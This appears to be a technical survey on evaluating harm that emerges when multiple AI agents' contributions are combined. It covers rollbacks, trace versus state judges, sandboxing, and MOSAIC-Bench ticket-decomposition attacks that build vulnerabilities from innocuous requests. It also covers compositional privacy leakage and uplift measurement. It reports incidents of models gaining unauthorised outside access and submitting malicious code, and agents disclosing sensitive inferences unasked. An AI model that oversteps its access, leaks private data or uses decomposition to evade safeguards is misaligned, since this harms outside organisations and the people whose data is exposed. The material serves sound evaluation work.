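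A rollback can also cause a lost update. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a text file, let a second writer edit another paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit. Restoring the agent's saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A three-way merge removed only the agent's edit in all four. When the second writer had changed the same line as the agent, the merge left the file unchanged for someone to resolve the conflict.

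In a similar test with Git, the command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer change and left the agent's in place. A log entry in the second timeline that reads "undid A's change" is therefore not enough, and the evaluator should check the contents of the resulting version. Restoring the whole program file might have removed B's upload too, while undoing the latest change might have left the full records in place.

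### Effects that no rollback undoes

The team cannot undo some effects of its agents' actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that an agent can exactly reverse from those it can only compensate for. For example, an agent can send a correction after sending an email, but the recipient still has the original.

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring a state exactly: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it can write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An evaluator who only wants to examine a past state in a test environment needs only the full record. Undoing the leak in the first timeline also requires that no stranger downloaded the report between 2:00 and 9:00.

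The wording of the hazard therefore matters. "Anyone on the internet can read customer records" stops being true when C closes the storage, but "Someone outside the company has a copy" stays true forever once a stranger has downloaded the file. An evaluator interested in lasting harm should keep a permanent list of emails, payments and downloads, and treat it as part of the environment state so that the last-state reading includes them.

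Restoring an agent to an earlier point can even repeat its effects on outside services. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the restored agent doesn't remember a payment or email it has already sent. It may send another, worded slightly differently, so the receiving service treats it as new. They surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of problems in all of them, including repeated emails and charges. An evaluator who restores agents should connect them to copies of outside services.

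### Which later pieces depend on an old version

When an agent revises an early piece, other agents may already have built on the old one. Rosen and Rosen use the term execution lineage for a way of running agents that keeps track of this. Each piece of work lists the pieces it uses, and together these lists form a graph. In Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, every piece v gets an identifier:

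id(v) = hash(instructions for v, inputs to v, id(u₁), …, id(u_m)),

where u₁ to u_m are the pieces that v uses directly. A change to one piece changes its identifier and the identifiers of everything that depends on it. The system reuses the saved output of every piece whose identifier is unchanged and rebuilds the rest.

Suppose an agent at the second office has made a mailing list from the uploaded report, and agent A then cuts the report to order numbers:

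| Piece | What it uses | After A's revision |
|---|---|---|
| A's code | Original program, support team's request | New version |
| B's code | Original program, second office's request | Keep |
| Storage settings | Website team's request | Keep |
| Merged program | A's code, B's code | Rebuild |
| Report in cloud storage | Merged program, customer database | Rebuild |
| Mailing list | Report in cloud storage | Rebuild |

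The mailing list will still contain customers' names and addresses until somebody rebuilds it. An evaluator who inspects only the revised program would miss this. The graph connects A's code to the mailing list in three steps, and an evaluator can draw it using only the parent versions and reads recorded in a good log.

The method may rebuild more than necessary. If A only corrects a comment in the code, every downstream identifier still changes, even though the program does the same thing.

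Rosen and Rosen tested their approach on a policy memo about expanding video appointments at a health system, with three runs per condition. In one task, the only new information concerned staff recruitment, which the memo didn't depend on. The system with the graph left the memo unchanged in all three runs. A model that received the old memo and the current sources rewrote the memo every time, and added the recruitment material in two runs. When told exactly what had changed, the model added that material in all three runs.

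In the other task, the researchers added a budget limit to an intermediate document. Every final memo reflected the limit, so they would all have passed a check of the memo alone. However, the memo also agreed fully with the intermediate documents only when the system used the graph. The test is small. The graph system also had dependency information that the others lacked, so the results show the value of that information more than a difference in writing ability.

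Choosing the assembly rule includes deciding whether to rebuild outdated outputs. The evaluator should keep the outdated mailing list unchanged if the goal is to find out what happened. The team should rebuild it if the evaluator wants to know what they would deliver next, because a model may produce something different when it writes the list again.

Withdrawing a piece of work is harder than revising it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, when a contributor leaves, shared memories typically have no way to trace what other agents have built from that contributor's entries.

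A test result applies only to the version that was tested, so a later edit makes a verdict of "harmless" out of date. Agents handle outdated evidence badly. In ten of Huang and colleagues' scenarios, evidence the agent had gathered went out of date during the task. None of the 17 systems they tested completed both the unchanged and the changed version of any of these tasks.

### Judging from the trace or from the environment

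A trace covers the whole history of a run but may not show what each action did. Inspecting the environment shows the results, but only as they are at that moment. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, November 2026) compared a judge that used the trace with one that used the environment's state. The trace judge was given the task, the agent's tool calls and its final message. The state judge was given neither the tool calls nor the final message, but could inspect the environment with read-only tools. Both used the same model and the same definition of harm. Every run had a single agent, so the study doesn't test multi-agent teams.

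The researchers used three collections of tasks. These are the results for the 127 real harms on which both judges gave a verdict:

| Tasks | Real harms | Caught by both | State judge only | Trace judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Web browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Desktop computer (OS-Harm) | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

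The state judge caught 78% of the harms, the trace judge caught 60%, and at least one of them caught 86%. The state judge did especially well in the browser, where it is hard to tell from a click what effect it had. On the desktop tasks it did slightly worse than the trace judge, partly because people had labelled harm in those runs by reading the traces. In eight of the ten cases that only the trace judge caught, the agent had followed a harmful instruction without changing anything in the environment.

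The extra coverage came with more false alarms. On 86 harmless desktop runs, the trace judge raised 6, the state judge 14, and the two together 15. On 53 harmless browser runs, neither judge raised any, but the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of them.

Giving one judge both sources worked less well than combining two separate verdicts. On the desktop tasks, the single judge caught 69% of the harms and raised 14 false alarms, while the two separate judges caught 77% of the harms. The single judge also investigated less, averaging 12.6 tool calls per run compared with the state judge's 24.1. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge that has an account of what happened stops investigating on its own. This fits the earlier result from Claw-Eval, where adding service logs to a judge's input didn't help it find more violations.

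Overall, the detailed results don't support the abstract's stronger claim that the single judge missed more harms than the state judge. Across all three collections, the single judge caught 102 of the 126 harms on which it gave a verdict, and the state judge caught 99 of 127.

Two of the harms that both separate judges missed were hard to detect by inspecting the environment only once. In one, an agent had deleted files, and the state judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. In the other, an agent had installed a keylogger whose effect had not yet appeared when the state judge looked. The single judge with both sources caught both harms. A state judge could also have caught the deletion by comparing the environment with a snapshot from before the run, and the keylogger's effect by looking again later. DecompBench's end-state checks would have the same two limitations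 without a snapshot or a later check.

The wording of a task can also mislead a trace judge. In a small test, the researchers kept the agent's harmful action and its result the same but added a statement that the work was authorised. The trace judge caught four of six without the statement and one of six with it, while the state judge caught all six both times. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

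Setia and colleagues recommend keeping the two verdicts separate and sending disagreements to a person. On the desktop tasks, the judges agreed on 84% of the runs and were wrong on 15% of those. The error rate was 20% when no runs were sent to a person and a run counted as harmful if either judge said it was.

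## Running the merged code in a sandbox

After merging the agents' code and choosing which version to judge, an evaluator still has to find out what it does. Some harmful properties are visible in the code, but others appear only when the program runs, and a harmful program may then delete files or publish data. Evaluators therefore run it in a sandbox, an environment that isolates the program from everything outside.

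### What reading the code can and can't settle

Reading the code is enough when the harm depends only on the code. A reader can spot a password written into the program or a line that deletes a folder. A reader can also check dead code, which doesn't execute when the program is tested.

The leak in the nightly report depends on the storage settings as well as the code, because the line `upload(path)` is the same whether the storage is public or private. The upload library may also have its own default setting. Other harms depend on timing. For example, two withdrawals that arrive together may both pass a balance check before either reduces the balance.

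The MOSAIC-Bench tests give a rough idea of how well automated code scanning detects security holes. Steinberg and Gal ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, on the reference solutions to all 199 chains of tickets. An attack on the running application had already confirmed a security hole in each solution. Semgrep gave at least one security warning for 87 of them (43.7%). It flagged all three chains in which an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but none of the eight that involved a gap between a check and the action relying on it.

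The figure of 87 may be too high, because any security warning counted, even one about a different part of the code. Semgrep is also a fairly simple tool. A language model can follow more of a program's logic, but its analysis still relies on guesses about settings and data that it isn't given.

### From a fresh container to a verdict

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the framework's documentation, explains how to run code in containers. An evaluator can use such containers to test merged code in seven steps:

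1. Start a fresh container. Inspect creates a separate sandbox for each test case, so one case can't affect the next. The evaluator then adds whatever the assembly rule requires, such as a database of invented customers and any old files in the report folder.
2. Pin the dependencies, meaning the libraries and other software the program needs, to exact versions. A label such as `python:3.12-bookworm` can refer to different software after an update, so AISI suggests adding a digest, which is a content hash. Suppose a newer upload library makes files private by default. Without pinning, the rebuilt nightly program would look harmless even if the company's copy leaked.
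3. Apply the merged changes to the right base version, in the order that the assembly rule gives. Any new libraries have to be installed before the network is off.
4. Wait for the program to start, by sending it a small request again and again until it answers or a time limit passes. An attack launched too early would fail to connect, and the evaluator might record the program as harmless.
5. Run the function check. For the nightly report, this means running the job and confirming that the second office can fetch the full records with its password.
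6. Restore the starting state, then run the hazard check. The evaluator runs the job again and tries to download the report without a password. Restoring the state first ensures that the check can't find a file left over from the function check.
7. Save the logs and a copy of the final state, then delete the container and its data.

Some details of Inspect can affect the verdict. Code runs in the container only when a check runs it through the sandbox interface, so a check that loads the merged program directly would run it on the evaluator's own machine. Inspect's built-in sandboxes also keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output by default and drop the rest without an error, so a check that searches long output for a customer's name could miss it. Inspect may also repeat a command that timed out, which could enter an order twice, but a setting turns these retries off.

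Steinberg and Gal build each application once and reuse its container, which makes setup roughly ten times faster than starting from scratch every time. To check whether parallel runs interfere with each other, they ran the same cases through eight parallel test processes and through a single process, and all 156 verdicts matched. Frequent interference is therefore unlikely, but something left over from an earlier trial could still have affected both arrangements in the same way.

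### Isolation from the network

An agent under test can use network access against outsiders. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this when it submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI (2026) analysed the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) commits the institute to justifying internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

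Merged code is usually an ordinary program that contacts whatever addresses are written into it but won't look for new ways to reach a goal. If the evaluator ran the nightly program with the company's real database and passwords, the test could publish the customers' records. Steinberg and Gal's containers hold only invented passwords and no real user data. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian government, recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

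An evaluator can easily leave the network on by accident. Inspect turns off network access in the configuration it generates, but a custom configuration replaces the generated one completely, so the container can reach the internet unless the evaluator repeats the setting. The setting also covers only processes inside the container, so a scoring program outside it can still go online.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Evaluators should therefore test the isolation before each series of runs, for example by trying to reach an outside address from inside the container and checking that the attempt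 fails.

Isolation can also hide the harm. With the network off, the nightly program can't upload anything, so the hazard check finds no public records. If the upload function ignores connection errors, the program will still finish normally and log that the report is done.

To test for the leak, the evaluator has to simulate the storage provider. Inspect can run several containers in one test, and an internal network lets them exchange data without reaching the internet. One container could run the nightly program, another could simulate the storage provider, and a third could act as the stranger's computer.

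The verdict then depends on how well the imitation handles permissions. Every upload will look like a leak if the imitation ignores passwords, and none will if it keeps everything private and has no equivalent of agent C's command. The company's real account might also have a general rule that blocks public access and would have prevented the leak, but an evaluator who doesn't know about the rule won't include it. An imitation also doesn't normally include other systems that react to a new file, such as a search engine that might copy the public report and keep showing it after C closes the storage.

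An evaluator can catch some of these differences by uploading a harmless file to a real, empty test account under each permission setting and comparing the results with the imitation's. Logging every request that the imitation doesn't support also helps, because the test can't show how the real service would have handled those requests.

The Next Web (2026) reports that security specialists are debating whether sandboxes should have controlled internet access, because a sealed sandbox may be too unlike the conditions of a real attack to measure what a model can do. The case for access is weaker when the sandbox runs only finished code, because an evaluator can often work out from the program and its settings which services to simulate, while an agent may decide to contact almost anything.

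### The MOSAIC-Bench tests

MOSAIC-Bench is the largest test of this kind covered here. Each of its 199 chains has three work tickets for one of ten web applications. Steinberg and Gal imagine an attacker, such as a malicious employee, who can write tickets and wants a security hole but never openly asks for one.

A single coding agent handles the three tickets one at a time, in separate sessions. It can see the code from earlier tickets but not the earlier conversations. The assembly rule is to apply all three tickets in order to the same application. As in DecompBench, one agent stands in for a team, and there are no parallel edits to merge.

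One chain concerns an application with user accounts. The first ticket is to add a free-form field for extra information about each user. The next is to let people update the field, and the resulting code copies in whatever the request contains. The updates disappear because the database library doesn't detect the change, so the last ticket is to fix this bug. The fix is a single line recommended in the library's manual. With that line added, any logged-in user can permanently store any attributes in their own record, including a claim to be an administrator.

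The unsafe copying was already in the code before the bug fix, but it had no lasting effect, so an attack on the running application would have failed. After the fix, the claimed role is stored in the extra field, but the user's actual role doesn't change. The stored claim becomes dangerous once other code trusts that field. The hazard check for this type of chain counts the stored attributes as a successful attack. A check for whether the user had become an administrator would not, so "exploitable" includes some vulnerabilities that do damage only if there is another mistake in the code.

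Each chain comes with a short program that attacks the running application using the same steps every time. Depending on the chain, the program might try to gain extra privileges or read a protected file. No model or human reviewer influences the verdict.

Steinberg and Gal kept a chain only if its reference solution was safe after one ticket and after two, but exploitable after all three. This doesn't prove that every ticket is necessary, because the condition doesn't cover the last ticket combined with only one of the others. A leave-one-out test, which rebuilds the artifact without each contribution in turn, would cover those cases.

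Steinberg and Gal tested nine coding agents, not including newer models such as GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5. Depending on the agent, between 53% and 86% of the chains of tickets ended in exploitable code, and the agents refused only two tickets across all runs. These rates don't measure how often ordinary tickets combine into a security hole, because Steinberg and Gal designed the chains to do so and kept about half of roughly 400 candidates.

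Separate sessions explain only part of the result. When the agents worked through all three tickets in one conversation, the rate of vulnerable code fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT 5.3, 15.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT 5.4. The same agents produced vulnerable code in 0% to 20.4% of cases when a single request asked for the whole change. Steinberg and Gal conclude that remembering the earlier tickets closes about half of the gap between divided and single requests, but their published rates for these four agents put the share lower, between about 4% and 35%.

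### Counting broken assemblies

A broken assembly is a combined result that an evaluator can't merge, build or start, so the hazard check can't run. In MOSAIC-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash produced 131 vulnerable applications, 55 secure ones and 13 broken ones. With v vulnerable, s secure and b broken results, an evaluator can calculate three rates:

leaving out broken results = v / (v + s) = 131 / 186 = 70.4%

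counting them as harmless = v / (v + s + b) = 131 / 199 = 65.8%

counting them as vulnerable = (v + b) / (v + s + b) = 144 / 199 = 72.4%

Of all attempts, 65.8% ended in a demonstrated security hole without anyone repairing the agent's work. Among working applications, 70.4% were exploitable, which is the relevant rate for a company that discards anything that won't start. If someone had repaired all 13 broken applications and all had been exploitable, the share of all attempts would have reached its maximum of 72.4%.

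The 53% to 86% range leaves out broken results. These are the three rates for all nine agents:

| Agent | Vulnerable | Secure | Broken | Broken left out | Broken as harmless | Broken as vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 171 | 28 | 0 | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 131 | 55 | 13 | 70.4% | 65.8% | 72.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 136 | 58 | 4 | 70.1% | 68.7% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 58 | 12 | 69.0% | 64.8% | 70.9% |
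| Minimax M2.7 | 126 | 67 | 6 | 65.3% | 63.3% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 | 66 | 10 | 65.1% | 61.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT 5.4 | 123 | 76 | 0 | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 117 | 82 | 0 | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 93 | 0 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

The choice of rate can change how the agents rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4 each produced 123 vulnerable applications, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher rate if broken results are excluded. Gemini 3 Flash has a slightly higher rate than Kimi K2.6 if broken results are excluded, but a lower rate if they are counted as harmless.

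These differences are small because few results were broken. Teams working in parallel may produce many more broken results. Suppose 100 merges result in 35 vulnerable programs, 15 secure ones and 50 that don't start. The vulnerability rate is 70% if the broken programs are excluded, but it could be between 35% and 85% if they were repaired. If an evaluator counts broken programs as harmless, a team looks safer the more often its work fails. Repairing the programs narrows the range, but the evaluator then writes part of the artifact. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

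A program can also start but not work as requested. In the test sequence that Steinberg and Gal describe, the attack runs as soon as the application responds, without a separate check that the application functions correctly. If an agent skipped the second ticket in the user-account chain, the application would start, the attack would fail and the result would count as secure. If ten of Gemini 3 Flash's 55 secure applications lacked a requested feature and all the vulnerable ones were complete, 131 of the 176 complete applications, or 74.4%, would be vulnerable.

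### Harms that a test can miss

Some tests give different results even when the code hasn't changed. This was the most common reason for rejecting candidate chains for MOSAIC-Bench, accounting for about 45% of rejections, or roughly 90 candidates. Rejecting them makes sense for a benchmark, which needs repeatable verdicts. But an evaluator judging a real program can't dismiss an attack just because it works only some of the time.

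If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works one time in five will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, and it takes 14 attempts to bring this below 5%. The evaluator should reset the environment before each attempt and run the same test on a version known to be harmful. If the attack sometimes fails there too, the problem may be with the test or the environment.

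Steinberg and Gal also checked their tests for false positives by manually repeating 100 successful attacks on freshly started applications. They confirmed all 100, though a false-positive rate of up to about 3% is still plausible with a sample of that size. The sample covered the five most common types of weakness, which make up 80 of the 199 chains.

The rate of missed holes is less certain. Every attack works on its chain's reference solution, which Steinberg and Gal take as evidence that the tests don't systematically miss holes. But an agent may create the same weakness in a slightly different form. For example, if the attack sends its request to one web address and the agent put the feature at another, the attack will fail even though the hole exists.

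A daytime check also misses the nightly upload, which runs at 2:00. Running the job by hand solves this, but it bypasses the scheduler, which may use a different account with different permissions. Another option is to change the time the program reads to 2:00. Containers normally share the clock of the machine they run on, so this requires either a tool that gives the program a false time or a virtual machine with its own clock. Moving the clock too far can cause new faults, such as making security certificates appear expired.

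Some triggers are harder to anticipate. A program might behave differently on the first day of the month, after its thousandth order or when it receives one particular number. No practical number of runs can cover every possible input, but it can help to search the code for dates, counters and unusual comparisons and then run the program under those conditions.

A hazard check also detects only the harm it was written to detect. Each MOSAIC-Bench attack tests for one vulnerability, so an application that counts as secure may have another that the agent added by mistake. In the nightly report example, trying to download the file as a stranger wouldn't reveal that the program also deletes old orders.

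For a broader check, the evaluator can run the original and merged programs in identical sandboxes and compare the files they change and the connections they attempt. Most differences will come from requested features. For the nightly report, the comparison would show the new upload, but also any deleted orders, which no hazard check covers.

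## Documents, plans and datasets that are combined only downstream

An evaluator can run merged code to find out what it does, but can't do this with documents, plans or datasets, so no compiler error or failed test will show that they were assembled incorrectly. Often the agents never join their parts, and the harmful whole appears only when a reader puts two of the parts side by side.

### Putting together text, plans and tables

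Suppose the company from the nightly report is moving offices, and several agents each write part of the staff handbook for the move. An evaluator who assembles the handbook has to order the passages, and their order can change their meaning. One agent writes "The new laptops arrive on Friday evening", and another writes "The alarm is off the following day". In that order, anyone with a copy learns that new laptops will be in an empty building on Saturday without an alarm. If a passage about Sunday's cleaning comes between the two sentences, the alarm seems to be off on Monday, when the staff are back. Both versions read smoothly, so the evaluator can't tell which one is wrong.

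Evaluators also need rules for duplicates and contradictions. Two agents may describe the same alarm test in different words, so a content hash won't reveal the duplicate. If one passage gives the day and the other also gives the hours, keeping only the shorter one makes the handbook less useful to a burglar. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the assembler. It may use only the answers supplied, has to merge those that overlap, and must keep contradictions instead of settling them. If the agents leave their parts scattered through an environment, a program has to collect them first, as Kothamasu and colleagues' program does with forged documents.

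In a plan, the evaluator has to match each step's assumptions with what the other steps do. Three agents plan the move of the company's file server:

| Step | Time | What it assumes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B: disconnect the old office's power | Sat 18:00 | Nothing | The old server stops |
| Agent A: copy all files to the new server | Sat 20:00 | The old server is running | A second copy exists |
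| Agent C: shred the old server's disks | Sun 09:00 | A second copy exists | The originals are gone |

Sorting the steps by time shows that the plan destroys the company's only copy of its files, because the copying can't start once the power is off. An evaluator can find this by going down the sorted list and checking each step's assumptions against the changes made so far. The example also shows that a step can look worse alone than combined with others. Agent C's step alone loses the files, adding A's step makes it safe, and adding B's step makes the plan harmful again.

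Datasets need a join, which matches rows from different tables by the fields they share. The evaluator has to decide which fields to match and which spelling differences to ignore, since a program won't treat "2010" and "NSW 2010" as the same postcode.

### Who does the joining

In an implicit combination, a later reader, program or process joins the agents' contributions, and none of the agents does. For example, somebody eventually puts the handbook into one file. The evaluator then has to combine the contributions as that later reader would.

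Sometimes an agent combines the information itself. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares a weekly expense report. The assistant reads a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the same lunch, a contact card that identifies the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It concludes that the user may be looking for a new job and includes this in the report to the user's manager. A judge can find the leak by reading the report, which states the conclusion. If the assistant had only attached the four records, the manager could have drawn the same conclusion from them, which would have been an implicit combination.

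Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 synthetic tasks in which two or more records together support a sensitive conclusion that no single record supports. They tested six models, one agent at a time. On average, the agents completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%, although no task required it. The disclosure rate was 78.7% when the conclusion needed two records and 93.4% when it needed five. The tasks were designed to invite such leaks, so these rates aren't estimates of how often ordinary assistants leak.

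*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, makes a related distinction between "inference", where one response is enough to deduce a private fact, and "composition", where it takes at least two. An evaluator can detect inference by reading the responses one by one, but has to combine them to detect composition.

### Two tables that share a postcode and a birth year

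Suppose the company asks agent A to publish a car-sharing list on the staff website. The list includes birth years because the insurer charges more for young drivers. Agent B publishes the results of a health survey with the names removed. The same eight employees are in both tables.

| Name | Postcode | Birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 2010 | 1961 |
| Baker | 2010 | 1984 |
| Chen | 2010 | 1984 |
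| Diaz | 2026 | 1961 |
| Evans | 2026 | 1975 |
| Ford | 2041 | 1975 |
| Green | 2041 | 1975 |
| Hill | 2041 | 1961 |

| Postcode | Birth year | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2041 | 1975 | High blood pressure |
| 2010 | 1984 | Asthma |
| 2026 | 1961 | Epilepsy |
| 2010 | 1961 | Diabetes |
| 2041 | 1961 | Arthritis |
| 2010 | 1984 | Depression |
| 2026 | 1975 | Migraine |
| 2041 | 1975 | High blood pressure |

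The car-sharing list contains no health data and the survey contains no names, but a colleague who matches them on postcode and birth year finds exactly one survey row each for Adams, Diaz, Evans and Hill. Ford and Green share a postcode and a birth year, so the colleague can't tell which row belongs to which of them, but both rows list high blood pressure, so the colleague still learns that they both have it. Only Baker and Chen keep some privacy, because one has asthma and the other depression, and the colleague can't tell which has which.

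| Fields matched | People matched to a single row | People whose condition is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 0 | 0 |
| Birth year only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 6 |

The harm rate in this example is four out of eight people if the evaluator counts single matches, and six out of eight if the evaluator counts disclosed conditions.

The count also relies on both tables covering the same people. If Hill had skipped the survey and the arthritis row belonged to someone who doesn't share a car, the join would still attach arthritis to Hill. The company can prevent the leak by changing either table. If agent B had published only the first two digits of each postcode, all eight employees would be in the same area, and nobody's condition would be certain.

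Statisticians call fields such as postcode and birth year quasi-identifiers. Qiao and colleagues trace the general idea to the "mosaic effect" in intelligence work, where analysts reconstruct a secret from pieces that aren't secret.

### The study of compositional privacy leakage

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested leaks of this kind with several agents. Each agent has its own table, such as one linking employee numbers to names. An adversary questions the agents and tries to work out a sensitive fact s\* that is in none of the tables. The definition is

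s\* = g(S),

where S is everything the adversary knows, meaning its background knowledge and its record of questions and answers, and g is the way it combines them. Compositional leakage occurs if the adversary recovers s\* although no agent ever disclosed it.

The adversary, Qwen3-32B in every run, assembles the agents' answers. In one scenario, its task is to identify which employees flew to Honolulu at the company's expense. It already has notes that link employee numbers to flights. It queries one agent about how each trip was paid for, another about names and departments, and a third about approvals, and then combines the answers. The researchers give the adversary a correct plan for every scenario, so it never fails for lack of one. They describe the resulting leakage as an approximate upper bound under optimal planning, though a more capable model could still do better at combining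 the answers.

There are 119 scenarios, with both sensitive and harmless conclusions. In the theory-of-mind defence, each agent considers the adversary's past questions and refuses if the adversary seems to be seeking a sensitive combination. In the consensus defence, the agents pool their records of the conversation and vote, and a single vote is enough to block.

| Model holding the tables | Defence | Adversary fails, sensitive conclusion | Adversary succeeds, harmless conclusion |
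|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Consensus | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Consensus | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | None | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Consensus | 88.0% | 66.3% |

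Patil and colleagues call the third column a blocking rate, but it counts every scenario in which the adversary failed, whether an agent refused or the adversary made a mistake. Without a defence, the adversary failed to reach 31.1% of the sensitive conclusions and 31.1% of the harmless ones against Qwen3-32B. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both failure rates were 34.1%. These two models may therefore have protected nothing, and the failures could come from an adversary that gets a third of such puzzles wrong. Against GPT-5, the adversary failed almost twice as often on sensitive conclusions as on harmless ones, so GPT-5 did withhold something.

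Both defences work, but they rely on a list of sensitive combinations that the researchers gave the agents. A real company would have to write that list itself, and ours hadn't thought of postcodes and birth years. Patil and colleagues recommend the consensus defence as the best balance between privacy and usefulness. That holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a simpler defence had a slightly higher combined score with the other two models.

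Leaks don't necessarily build up steadily as agents talk. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports that 62.2% of first-time disclosures, across all the channels it monitored, occurred between the first and third steps of its observation periods. Later turns added little. The study counts protected values as agents disclose them, so it bears more on direct leaks than on joins like the two-table example. In a fixed chain of agents, later agents reuse earlier outputs and can pass on private information without seeing its source. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures this with mutual information, a statistic for how much one variable reveals about another.

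### An assembler with only a dictionary

A spreadsheet can join the two tables using a one-sentence rule, without background knowledge about the employees. Combining text usually requires an assembler that understands it, and such an assembler also brings its own knowledge.

*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that filters on a model's outputs have limits because users can combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one. Taken to its extreme, this argument applies to every text ever written. Suppose an evaluator gives a capable model only a dictionary and asks it to assemble a harmful document. Every word of the document is in the dictionary, so if the model succeeds, the evaluator could report that harmless parts had combined into something dangerous.

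But nobody would blame the dictionary. If it has 65,536 words, picking one takes 16 yes-or-no choices, and a 500-word document takes 8,000. The model makes all of these choices, so everything that makes the document harmful comes from the model. Real contributions lie somewhere between the dictionary and the two tables, and a successful assembly alone doesn't show where.

Assembly can also make the contributions look harmless when they contain all the material needed for a harmful document. A weak assembler may miss a combination that an expert would easily find, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may find it but leave it out. An evaluator who repairs merged code can keep the added lines in a separate patch, but a model that writes a document from ten contributions mixes its own information with theirs throughout the text.

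### The same assembler without the contributions

To separate the two, the evaluator needs a baseline: the same assembler with the same instructions and the same goal, but without the agents' contributions. The difference in success is the contributions' share:

uplift = success rate with the contributions − success rate without them.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a finer measure for multiple-choice questions. An adversary model breaks a forbidden question into harmless ones, puts them to a better-informed model and then answers the original question. Let p₀ be the probability it gives to the correct answer beforehand and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leaked information is

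leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

With natural logarithms, an assembler that goes from 25% to 90% gains 1.15, and one that goes from 85% to 90% gains only 0.05. Both reach the same probability, but the answers made little difference to the second. The factor p₁ keeps changes between small probabilities from counting too much. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% multiplies the probability by nine, just as a rise from 10% to 90% does, but its score is a hundred times lower.

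The two runs together can have four outcomes:

| With the contributions | Without them | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | The contributions made a difference |
| Harmful | Harmful | The assembler could do it alone |
| Harmless | Harmless | The parts are insufficient, or the assembler is too weak or refused |
| Harmless | Harmful | The contributions misled the assembler or prompted it to refuse |

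Private data is the easiest case. Patil and colleagues use synthetic records, so the adversary can't know the answer in advance. The baseline should therefore be close to zero, apart from lucky guesses. The baseline matters much more for know-how, because a language model may have learned the same material in training.

Contributions that show zero uplift may still be harmful. They add nothing for an assembler that already has all the information in them, but they might help a person who knows less. The baseline should therefore resemble the people the evaluator is worried about.

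### A weak assembler with strong helpers

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) pairs a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that mostly complies. In one experiment, the goal is a program that does an ordinary job but contains a deliberate security flaw. The strong model writes the program without being told about the flaw, and the weak model then adds it. The experiment has 300 such tasks, and GPT-4 judges whether each program does its job and has the flaw.

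In the first of two baselines, a single model gets the whole request at once. In the second, one model does both the writing and the editing, which shows whether splitting the work helps even without the stronger model.

| Weak model | Whole request, alone | Both steps, alone | Editing Claude 3 Opus's program | Gain over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
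| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded. The baselines show that almost all of Llama's success depends on Claude 3 Opus's work, while Mixtral's gain is small enough that chance may explain it. An evaluator who reported only the fourth column would miss this difference and conclude that Claude 3 Opus's programs were nearly as useful to Mixtral as to Llama. Splitting the work doesn't explain the gains, since it lowered the success of both Mistral models when they worked alone.

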